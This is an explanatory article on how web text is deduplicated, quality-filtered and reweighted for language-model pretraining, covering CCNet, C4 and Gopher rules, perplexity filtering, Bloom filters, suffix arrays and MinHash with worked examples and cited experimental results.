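# Deduplication, quality filtering and domain reweighting of language-model pretraining data

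## What pretraining corpora contain and how a curation step is measured

Deduplication, quality filtering and domain reweighting are the main steps that turn raw text, mostly from the web, into training data for a large language model. Deduplication removes repeated text, quality filtering discards or down-weights poor text, and domain reweighting sets the share of each kind of source, such as Wikipedia, code or general web pages. Practitioners call the whole process data curation.

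Curation comes before pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model. Over 90% of the computation behind the open models that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents went into the base model, before any tuning for chat or other uses. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. A training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that word more probable, repeating this at trillions of positions.

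Researchers measure both corpora and training runs in tokens rather than words. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Common words are usually single tokens, while a rare word such as "unfilterable" might become "un", "filter" and "able".

### What Common Crawl supplies

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots. Its pages make up 8.14 trillion of the roughly 9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 pool (the text available before the final selection) and 76.1% of the 6-trillion-token training mix. The much smaller corpus in *OPEN-1B* (2026) is about 80% web text.

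*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB uncompressed, from two weeks of crawling. Only 0.7 billion of its addresses were new to the archive, so about two thirds of the snapshot revisits addresses from earlier crawls. Anyone who combines several snapshots will therefore get many pages several times.

Common Crawl's *Get Started* page describes the three forms in which each snapshot comes. WARC files hold the raw pages with their HTML code, WAT files hold metadata such as links, and WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the pages. Starting from the WET files takes far less storage and bandwidth, since in August 2026 they came to 5.84 TiB compressed, against 84.78 TiB for the WARC files. However, the extraction keeps nearly all the text on a page, including menus. Common Crawl's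 own sample, the Wikipedia article on Saturn, opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu", "move to sidebar" and a column of further links before the article text.

Menus are the mildest of the problems. Some invented examples of what else turns up in a crawl:

- A recipe page with one useful line: "Log in. Cart (0). Accept all cookies. Simmer the oats for five minutes. Share this. You may also like."
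- A template with a slot for the town: "Need a plumber in Dayton? Our Dayton plumbers know Dayton." The same page exists for 4,000 other towns.
- Spam for search engines: "cheap watches best watches buy cheap watches online best price".
- A press release that 300 news sites reprinted, each under its own masthead.
- "Livraison gratuite dès 40 euros d'achat" (free delivery on orders over 40 euros), in a corpus meant to be English.

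In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran standard filters over a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. A filter for English left 28.2% of the tokens. A rule against pages that repeat their own lines and phrases left 45.3% on its own. A fuller set of such rules, including the English filter, left 13%, and adding deduplication and a trained quality classifier left 2.1%. Most of what the English filter removed was presumably good text in other languages, so these figures don't measure how much of the web is junk.

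Duplicates also remain in data that has already been cleaned. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several public datasets, three of them derived from Common Crawl, and removed 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates, mostly from overlap among those three. *OPEN-1B* combined two of the same three datasets without removing the overlap.

### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

To find out whether a curation step helped, researchers run an ablation: they train two models that differ only in that step and compare them. The usual yardstick is loss on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. For a text of n tokens,

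loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the three tokens "Add some salt" probabilities of 0.08, 0.2 and 0.5, their negative natural logarithms are 2.53, 1.61 and 0.69. The mean of these, 1.61, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.61, or 5. A model that gave equal probability to five tokens at every step, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

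The best run by Mohri and colleagues on their unfiltered sample reached a loss of 3.37, a perplexity of about 29. Assigning equal probability to every token in their vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8, a perplexity near 49,000. Losses and perplexities are comparable only between models that share a tokenizer and a held-out text. Perplexity can also serve as a quality score for documents, as it does in CCNet, an early pipeline for cleaning Common Crawl.

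Downstream accuracy, a model's score on benchmark tasks such as multiple-choice exam questions, is closer to what most people want from a model, but it is hard to measure usefully with small models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained 80-million-parameter models on 1.6 billion tokens, which were either all different or a small set repeated 32 times. Repetition raised the average held-out loss from 4.81 to 5.48, nearly doubling the perplexity, but average accuracy fell only from 28% to 26%. Most of the questions had four options, so both models were more or less guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall.

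Another weakness of accuracy is that it rises if benchmark questions have leaked into the training text. To guard against this, *MobileLLM-R2* deleted every document that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark item, about 2.3 million in total.

Full-size training runs are expensive, so builders test most choices on a proxy model, a small model whose results they use to predict those of a large one. The Olmo 3 team kept a 150-billion-token version of its 6-trillion-token mix for such experiments, with almost the same share of web text. How reliably small experiments predict full-size results is a separate question.

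### Three operations on a pool of text

Deduplication compares documents with each other and removes surplus copies, even of excellent text. Quality selection assesses each document on its own, using a rule or examples of good text. Setting domain proportions determines how often training draws on each group of documents, without assessing them individually.

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, describe the same distinction in terms of copies. A filter keeps zero or one copy of each document, while mixing can include any whole number of copies, so a document from a favoured group may appear several times. They also split every method into a utility function, which scores a document, and a selection mechanism, which decides what to do with the score. This split is useful because two teams can share a classifier and still build very different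 corpora by setting different cut-offs. Researchers also disagree on what the score should capture. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, notes that the field lacks a common definition of data quality, and that some researchers count diversity as part of it while others treat it separately.

Finding repeats is easy when the wording matches. When two pages make the same points in different words, the comparison needs embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a trained model assigns to a document so that similar documents end up close together. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

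cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

Domain proportions bring in repetition, which researchers count in epochs. One epoch is one pass through a training set, so the number of epochs is the tokens trained on divided by the unique tokens available. *OPEN-1B* had a token budget of 400 billion and a mix of about 450 billion, which makes 0.89 epochs, and no document came up twice. With several domains, each has its own count. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write it as

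r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the domain weight (the share of training tokens from that domain), D_total the token budget and D_target the number of unique tokens in the domain. If Wikipedia supplies 5 billion tokens and gets 20% of a 100-billion-token run, training passes over it four times. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, saw its Wikipedia portion 3.4 times and its Common Crawl portion less than once, as Jha and colleagues recount.

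The formula also shows why the three operations interfere with each other. Deduplication and filtering both shrink D_target, so the remaining text is repeated more unless curators lower the weight to match.

### Fixed token budget or fixed pool

A good deal of apparent disagreement about filtering comes from two different ways of setting up the experiment.

In the fixed-budget design, every model trains on the same number of tokens, and there is enough raw text that no filter runs short. A stricter filter just draws on a larger pool. In the fixed-pool design, every filter gets the same raw text. A stricter filter leaves less of it, and training has to go round what is left more often. Here are both designs for a run of 30 billion tokens, with a loose filter that keeps 30% of the raw text and a strict one that keeps 3%:

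| Design | Filter | Raw text needed or given | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | loose | 100 billion | 30 billion | 1 |
| Fixed budget | strict | 1,000 billion | 30 billion | 1 |
| Fixed pool | loose | 100 billion | 30 billion | 1 |
| Fixed pool | strict | 100 billion | 3 billion | 10 |

The fixed-budget rows compare the value of the text per token. The fixed-pool rows also reflect the harm from nine extra passes, which can easily reverse the result.

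Jha and colleagues compared raw Common Crawl text with DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered version of it, using 80-million-parameter models and runs of 1.6 billion tokens. The filtered text gave lower loss when repetition was held equal. But the filter keeps only about one token in forty, so they also compared 1.6 billion raw tokens seen once with 50 million filtered tokens seen 32 times. The raw text did better in that comparison. They expect that moderate filtering with moderate repetition would beat both.

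Sedova and colleagues found a similar reversal with models of about 100 million parameters. They ranked web documents with a quality classifier and trained on a mixture of high-scoring documents and general web text. When they cut every high-scoring set to about 135 million tokens, the top 1% gave the lowest loss, followed by the top 5%, 10% and 20%. These sets were all repeated about the same number of times, so the comparison isolates quality as a fixed-budget experiment does. When the sets kept their natural proportions, the top 1% came to only 26 million tokens. By 30 billion training tokens, its loss was 2.80 (perplexity 16.4), against 2.33 (perplexity 10.3) for documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Even at a domain weight of 10%, a run of that length passes over 26 million tokens about 115 times. The strictest filter gave the higher loss even though the held-out text was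 the classifier's own training data, which if anything should favour that filter.

Runs with the same token budget can still differ in how often they repeat data, because the filtered text may be too small to fill the budget. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German models, every run has 100 billion tokens, but the strictest selection holds only 28 billion, so training on it takes about 3.6 passes.

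A filtered corpus usually has enough tokens to train a small model without repeating data, but it may not have enough for the largest models. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, or more than five epochs of DCLM-Baseline. Results from a fixed token budget are therefore weak evidence for choosing data for a model that large.

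### Ways of stating a gain

Researchers report the benefit of a curation step in points of accuracy, in loss or perplexity, or in training compute saved. An accuracy gain from 40% to 42% is two points, or 5% in relative terms. A drop of 0.03 in loss lowers perplexity by about 3%, whatever the starting level.

Compute takes a little more work. The standard estimate, which Mohri and colleagues also use, is

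training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOPs). Roughly two of the six come from running the model forwards on a token, and four from working out how to adjust each parameter. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the count covers only the ones in use.

Training a one-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of uncurated text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹¹, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If the same model reaches the same loss after 250 billion tokens of curated text, it uses 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is 37.5% less. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so the last 150 billion uncurated tokens may have lowered it by only 0.03 nats. The same experiment can therefore be described as "3% lower perplexity" at 250 billion tokens or "over a third less compute" to reach the same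 loss, so it is useful to check which measure an abstract reports.

The saving also excludes the compute used for curation. Scoring a trillion-token pool with a one-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, since it needs only the forward pass. In this example, that is more than twice the compute the curated text saved, so scoring is worthwhile only if several models, or a much larger one, will train on the result.

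Sometimes no compute figure exists because one of the two models never catches up. Mohri and colleagues' smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still performed worse after 100 billion training tokens when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and its loss curve showed no sign of overtaking theirs. With at least 330 million parameters and enough training, models performed better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

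## Cleaning a web crawl with CCNet

CCNet is a pipeline that removes repeated paragraphs from a Common Crawl snapshot, sorts the pages by language and scores them by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues built it at Facebook AI (*CCNet*, 2019) to get large corpora in many languages, including some whose Wikipedia is too small to train a good model. Later pipelines have mostly replaced its quality score but still follow much the same steps.

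### One page through the pipeline

Here is an invented page about a bridge in a French village, as it might appear in a WET file:

> Accept all cookies
>
> Page 2 of 7
>
> Le vieux pont a 3 arches. La crue a emporté le parapet.
>
> All rights reserved.

The French means "The old bridge has 3 arches. The flood carried away the parapet."

CCNet first groups the WET files into 5 GB shards, which separate machines can process in parallel. It divided the February 2019 snapshot into 1,600 shards of about 1.6 million pages each.

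Next it normalises every paragraph by lower-casing the letters, replacing numbers with 0, and stripping punctuation and accents. The French paragraph becomes "le vieux pont a 0 arches la crue a emporte le parapet". "Page 2 of 7" and "Page 5 of 9" on another site both become "page 0 of 0". It uses the normalised text only for comparison.

CCNet then computes a SHA-1 hash of each normalised paragraph and keeps the first 64 bits as a key. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same number. Different texts could share a key, but 64 bits allow 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, so the chance of any accidental match among 1.5 billion different paragraphs is about 6%.

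CCNet removes paragraphs with duplicate keys. On the bridge page, it removes "Accept all cookies", "Page 2 of 7" and "All rights reserved", and keeps the French paragraph. It matches the normalised text exactly, so a version of that paragraph with "3 belles arches" would get a different key and be kept. Finding near-duplicates like that requires another method, such as MinHash.

The remaining text goes to fastText's language identifier, a small classifier that uses short runs of characters to score each of 176 languages between 0 and 1. CCNet assigns the page to the top-scoring language if its score is above 0.5, and otherwise discards the page. Suppose the bridge page now scores 0.97 for French. With the three English lines still in place, it might have scored 0.45 for French and 0.4 for English, and CCNet would have discarded it.

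The last step is the quality score. For 48 languages, Wenzek and colleagues trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram language model on Wikipedia. A 5-gram model predicts each token from the four before it, using counts from its training text. Many five-token sequences on the web never occur in Wikipedia, so the model needs some way to give them a probability. Kneser-Ney smoothing does this by mixing in predictions from shorter contexts:

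P(w | c) = max(N(c w) − d, 0) / N(c) + λ(c) × P(w | c′)

Here c is the previous four tokens, N is the number of occurrences in the training text, d is a small discount subtracted from every count, c′ is c without its first token, and λ(c) is the share of probability that the discounts free up. For the shorter contexts, the method counts how many different tokens come before a sequence rather than how often the sequence occurs. "Angeles" is a common word but nearly always follows "Los", so it gets a low probability after an unfamiliar context.

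CCNet splits the documents in each language into three equal bands by perplexity, called head (the lowest, most like Wikipedia), middle and tail. If the French model gives what is left of the bridge page a perplexity of 300, and the French cut-offs are 250 and 500, the page falls in the middle band.

### Design choices and their costs

Duplicated paragraphs make up 70% of the text in a snapshot. Many of the copies are in the same shard. When Wenzek and colleagues compared a shard only with itself, 42% of its characters remained, and when they compared it across 100 shards, 28% remained. They chose blocks of 50 shards to limit memory use, since the 1.5 billion keys for a block fit into 40 GB of RAM. However, each block covers only 3% of the snapshot, so a press release that appears once in each of ten blocks is kept ten times.

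CCNet also processed each snapshot separately, on the grounds that monthly snapshots overlapped little. That assumption is not safe now, because about two thirds of the addresses in the August 2026 snapshot were already in the archive.

CCNet builds on an earlier pipeline that identified languages before removing duplicates. Wenzek and colleagues tried both orders on 1% of the snapshot. Deduplicating first yielded more documents, and low-resource languages gained most. Cookie warnings and menus are often in English even when the rest of the page is not. When language identification came first, this text led the classifier to label such pages as English or to reject them.

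CCNet uses separate cut-offs for each language because perplexities are not comparable across languages. The English model, for instance, was trained on over 40 times as much Wikipedia text as the Gujarati one. Dividing each language's pages into equal thirds avoids this problem, but it makes "head" a relative grade, because the head includes a third of the pages in every language, however poor that language's web pages are.

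The whole process took about nine hours per snapshot on 5,000 processor cores. Removing duplicate paragraphs took 40% of the time in the main pass. Perplexity scoring took only 13%, because it used a 5-gram model, which runs faster than a neural one. The output covered 174 languages and included 532 billion tokens of English. It also included 440 MB of Burmese text, compared with 153 MB in Wikipedia.

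### What the model tests compared

To compare the three bands, Wenzek and colleagues trained fastText word embeddings (one vector per word) on each band and tested them with analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ...". The English embeddings scored 77.9 for the head, 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail, and the Polish ones scored 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. The English gap was wider on the grammatical questions, at 75.3 for the head and 57.3 for the tail, so the head's advantage does not come only from questions about capital cities, which might favour text that resembles an encyclopedia.

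CCNet also compares its text with Wikipedia as training data for BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. The models were tested on XNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Averaged over English, Russian, Chinese and Urdu, accuracy was 75.9% with CCNet text and 72.6% with Wikipedia. The largest gain was in Urdu, from 57.3% to 64.3%, but the Urdu data consisted of 2.2 GB of CCNet text against 106 MB of Wikipedia. English is the fairer comparison because the two sets were of similar size (21 GB and 16 GB). Accuracy in English was 85.0% with CCNet text and 82.8% with Wikipedia.

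The BERT test compares CCNet's head with Wikipedia, not with unfiltered crawl text or the other two bands. It is good evidence that cleaned web text can replace Wikipedia, but it doesn't show whether the perplexity filter helped. The only evidence on that comes from the word embeddings, which are very different from a modern language model.

Wenzek and colleagues also kept the tail and let users decide whether to drop it. Alongside keyword lists, it contained valid text whose vocabulary is unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums.

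### The hand-written rules of C4 and Gopher

In the same year, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, cleaned the April 2019 snapshot without any quality model. Their corpus, C4 (short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), holds about 750 GB of English text. Its main rules are:

- Keep only lines that have at least 3 words and end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
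- Drop pages with fewer than 5 sentences.
- Drop pages with a curly bracket (usually a sign of code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or any word from a list of obscenities.
- Drop pages that a language detector does not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

Albalak and colleagues reverse the two length limits, reporting them as 5 words and 3 sentences, but *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, gives the original figures.

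Raffel and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing for CCNet, training the same model on about 34 billion tokens of C4 and on the same number from a 6.1 TB version without the filtering rules. Training on C4 gave a score of 83.28 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 81.46 for the unfiltered version. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, the scores were 71.36 and 68.04. Part of the gain may come from deduplication, because C4 also drops repeated three-sentence passages. The unfiltered version had already been through the English detector, so the gain over raw crawl text is probably larger.

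DeepMind wrote a longer set of rules for the web text behind Gopher, its language model of 2021. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the thresholds, among them:

- between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters
- a letter in at least 80% of the words
- at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"
- no more than 30% duplicate lines, and no more than 20% of all characters in the most frequent two-word phrase

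The spam text "cheap watches best watches buy cheap watches online best price" fails several of these rules. It has only ten words, none of them on the list of eight, and "cheap watches" makes up over 40% of its characters. But an English version of the bridge page would also fail both sets of rules, just because it is short.

DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5 GB samples from successive stages of its pipeline. The filtering rules sharply lowered the loss on held-out text, and removing duplicate documents lowered it further. The team chose rules over a classifier trained on Wikipedia partly because it feared the classifier would exclude some dialects.

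Both sets of rules are still in use. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline with fastText's 176-language identifier and DeepMind's repetition thresholds. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) adapted the C4 and Gopher rules to German, with German stop words and different word lengths. They trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The model trained on documents that passed the rules did better on German benchmarks than the one trained on rejected documents.

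### Which perplexity band to keep

CCNet treats low perplexity as a sign of quality. DeepMind decided against ranking documents by likelihood, partly because repetitive text can get a high likelihood even under a model trained on good text.

A neural model can give a repetitive page low perplexity because it can predict each repetition from the earlier ones. Suppose a page repeats one 20-token sentence ten times. The loss per token might be 4 on the first copy and 0.1 on the rest. The average is then (4 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.49, which lowers the perplexity from 55 to 1.6. CCNet's 5-gram models are less affected because they use only the previous four tokens as context, so they score every copy about the same. They can still give low perplexity to a page made up of stock phrases that are common in Wikipedia.

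In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the bands directly. They took 7.6 billion tokens from a Common Crawl snapshot, already cleaned with rules, and scored them with neural reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained new models on the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking. Models trained on the middle did best, and those trained on the lowest part did worst. With the largest reference model, keeping the middle 50% lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with using everything. The gain is small, but the model trained on half the data also repeated it about twice as often.

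In one of their comparisons, data selected with a reference model trained on Wikipedia, as CCNet's is, gave 0.69% lower test perplexity than data selected with a model of the same size trained on Common Crawl. But the best selection with the Wikipedia model was the middle 70%, which leaves out the pages most like Wikipedia.

In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) measured downstream accuracy instead. They trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on part of a corpus, scored the rest with it, kept half and trained a one-billion-parameter model on the result. They did this for the Pile, which has 22 sources and is only about 16% general web text, and for Dolma, which is 81% Common Crawl. The scores below are averages over 33 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

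| Part of the corpus kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The lowest-perplexity band did worse than no filtering on both corpora. The best band was the middle one on Dolma and the highest on the Pile, so a setting that works on one corpus may do harm on another. Selecting for high perplexity also nearly doubled the share of the Pile's web sources and cut code and scientific papers by at least a factor of three. Some of the gain on the Pile may come from this change in domain proportions rather than from the difficulty of the text.

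Ankner and colleagues also found that filtering improved accuracy but worsened test perplexity. On the Pile, keeping the high band raised perplexity on held-out text from 7.83 to 8.51. Filtering changes the mix of text that the model learns from, which puts the model at a disadvantage on a test set drawn from the unfiltered corpus. Marion and colleagues relied mainly on that kind of test set, so they may have understated the benefit of filtering.

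None of these experiments used CCNet's 5-gram models. Ankner and colleagues point out that an n-gram model trained on curated text measures how much a page resembles that text, whereas a neural model trained on the corpus itself measures something closer to the page's difficulty. The results are therefore strong evidence against keeping only the lowest-perplexity band under a neural model, but weaker evidence against relying on CCNet's head.

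### Reuse and replacement

Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) were early users of CCNet. For *CCMatrix*, they ran it on ten snapshots, got 32.7 billion unique sentences in 38 languages, and searched these for translation pairs. Others have used only its 5-gram models. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a French-led corpus whose builders used the models to find badly scanned documents. For some sources, they kept French passages only if their perplexity was between 10 and 1,000, which removed overly predictable text as well as garbled text. RedPajama, an open web corpus, includes CCNet perplexity among its quality measures.

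Newer pipelines usually rely on a trained classifier as the main quality filter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, still compute perplexity, with a neural model of 0.6 billion parameters, but use it to remove only about 2% of their data. They report removing samples with extremely low perplexity, whereas CCNet's tail is the high-perplexity text. They set the thresholds by inspecting high-perplexity samples, though, so "low" may be a slip. A fastText classifier then selects the good text. The pipeline in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) also ends with a fastText classifier, one version of which was trained on instruction data and plain-language explanations instead of Wikipedia. Gold and colleagues had a language model grade 1.4 million documents for educational value, then trained a small model to predict those grades for the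 rest of the corpus.

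## Removing exact and near-duplicate text

CCNet's paragraph hashes catch a repeated cookie notice but miss the same notice with one word changed. Other methods tolerate more variation, but they require more compute and are more likely to delete useful text.

### Document hashes and Bloom filters

The method that takes the least compute hashes each whole document and drops any document whose hash has already appeared. It finds only identical copies. It also has to store every distinct hash, which takes 8 GB for a billion 64-bit hashes.

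A Bloom filter does the same job in less memory but sometimes marks a new document as a repeat. It is a row of m bits, all 0 at the start. For each document, k hash functions each pick one bit. If all k bits are already 1, the filter treats the document as a repeat. Otherwise the document is new, and the filter sets those bits to 1.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact repeat, but it can mistake a new document for an old one if other documents happen to have set all its bits. After n documents, the chance of this is about

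(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per document and 7 hash functions, a Bloom filter for a billion documents takes 1.25 GB, and the chance of wrongly deleting a unique document reaches 0.8% by the time the filter is full. Adding another billion documents to the same filter raises that chance to 14%. Builders therefore need to estimate the size of the corpus before they start.

Dolma's builders used Bloom filters to find repeated URLs, documents and paragraphs, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The builders of RealNews, a corpus of news articles from Common Crawl, also used a Bloom filter, but they stored only a hash of each article's first 100 characters. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues later found that 13.63% of the articles were still near-duplicates (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021). One Reuters story about motorcycles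 appeared twice because one copy began with a photo caption, which changed its hash.

### Suffix arrays for shared passages

Different pages can share a long passage, such as a company description or a returns policy. One of Lee and colleagues' two methods removes repeated passages of at least 50 tokens and leaves the rest of each document in place.

The method joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts all its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. For the string "banana", the sorted order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same text end up next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours in a single pass. Here the neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana". The sorted list, called a suffix array, stores only the starting positions (6, 4, 2,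 1, 5, 3), because storing the suffixes themselves would take far too much space.

The threshold of 50 tokens is cautious. Phrases shorter than 10 tokens often recur in ordinary prose, but Lee and colleagues found no accidental matches among the 25-token matches they inspected, and they doubled that length for safety. Building the array for C4 took just under 12 hours on a 96-core machine, and the result took up 1.5 TB. They also warn that, because attributions often recur across pages, cutting repeated passages may remove a credit and leave the text it belongs to.

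*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a multilingual corpus whose builders first looked for near-duplicates with SimHash, which gives similar documents similar hashes. SimHash marked about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates, but some of the long ones were false matches. For documents of more than 6,000 characters, the team stopped discarding SimHash matches and used suffix arrays to find shared passages instead. On average, they found that 21.67% of the data, in bytes, was duplicated.

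### MinHash

MinHash compares whole documents and tolerates small scattered differences, such as the town names in a plumber's template. It treats each document as a set of shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. With five-word shingles, "Need a plumber in Dayton today?" gives "need a plumber in dayton" and "a plumber in dayton today". The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

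J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the plumber's page has 104 words, which form 100 five-word shingles, and names the town in three widely separated places. Each town name belongs to five shingles, so the Dayton and Toledo versions share 85 shingles and have 15 unique ones each. Their similarity is 85/115, or 0.74.

A billion documents make 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to compare this way. MinHash instead uses a hash function that gives every shingle an effectively random number, and records only the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard index. The two plumber pages, for example, contain 115 different shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the lowest number. If that shingle is one of the 85 on both pages, the pages have the same minimum; otherwise only one page contains it, and the other page's minimum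 is higher. The minimums therefore match with probability 85/115, which is the pages' Jaccard index.

One hash function gives only a yes or a no, so pipelines use a hundred or more. Locality-sensitive hashing then divides the resulting minimums into b bands of r hashes each. Two documents match if they agree on every hash in at least one band. A program can find the matches by sorting documents into buckets by band, without comparing all the pairs. For documents with similarity s, the probabilities are:

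- one hash agrees: s
- all r hashes in a band agree: s^r
- a band has at least one disagreement: 1 − s^r
- all b bands have at least one disagreement: (1 − s^r)^b
- at least one band agrees completely: 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles and 14 bands of 8 hashes for FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If two pages have a similarity of 0.75, all 8 hashes in a band match with probability 0.75⁸, or 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 bands match is 0.90¹⁴, or 0.23, so the method catches 77% of such pairs. It has a 73% chance of catching the two plumber pages. If the template named the town six times, their similarity would be 70/130, or 0.54, and the chance would fall to 9%.

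Adding bands makes a match more likely at every similarity, and adding hashes to each band makes it less likely. At a similarity of 0.75, 28 bands of 8 hashes would catch 95% of pairs, while 14 bands of 10 would catch 56%. Increasing both makes the curve steeper, so the method more reliably separates pairs just above the threshold from those just below it. The table gives the chance of a match for three settings used in practice.

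| Setting | s = 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 bands of 8 | 21% | 56% | 77% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 450 bands of 20 | 2% | 30% | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 bands of 13 | 3% | 18% | 38% | 68% | 92% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues used the setting in the second row, which needs 9,000 hashes per document, compared with FineWeb's 112. Penedo and colleagues judged that its sharper cut-off did not justify the extra computation and storage. Li and colleagues used the setting in the third row because they wanted to catch only documents that are at least 90% similar.

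Lee and colleagues also checked every match and kept it only if its actual Jaccard index and edit similarity were both above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer document. FineWeb's pipeline has no such check, so it treats about a fifth of pairs with a Jaccard index of 0.6 as duplicates.

### Chains of matches

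Many pipelines group matching documents into clusters and keep one document from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

If the 104-word page has five versions, each changing three more words than the one before, neighbouring versions have a similarity of 0.74 and will probably match. The first and fifth differ in twelve words, so they share 40 of 160 shingles, a similarity of 0.25, and would almost never match directly. But if every neighbouring pair matches, the pipeline groups all five versions together and keeps only one.

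Most of the clusters that Lee and colleagues found in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 documents. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system that doesn't build clusters, partly because common boilerplate would produce enormous ones. Within a new batch of data, it removes any page that shares a band with an earlier page. This is less drastic than clustering, but a page can still be removed because it resembles one that was itself removed.

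### What happened to models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues applied both their methods to four English datasets: C4, RealNews, the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages) and LM1B (30 million single sentences of news text). The builders of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates.

| Dataset | Training documents that are near-duplicates | Training tokens in repeated 50-token passages | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in training |
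|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

LM1B has few repeated passages because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. In C4, 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated passage. Much of this duplicated text was machine-generated, such as flight offers that differed only in the cities and dates. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times.

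They then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models for about two epochs each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated passages. They also trained three 110-million-parameter models on each version to see how much results varied between runs.

Models trained on the three versions of C4 had about the same perplexity on its validation set, although the deduplicated versions were smaller. On validation documents that had a near-duplicate in the original training set, the models trained on deduplicated data did worse, as expected if the original model had partly memorised that text. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity by almost 3 points. The small models varied by about 1 point between runs, so this gain is probably real, but the comparison used only one large model per version.

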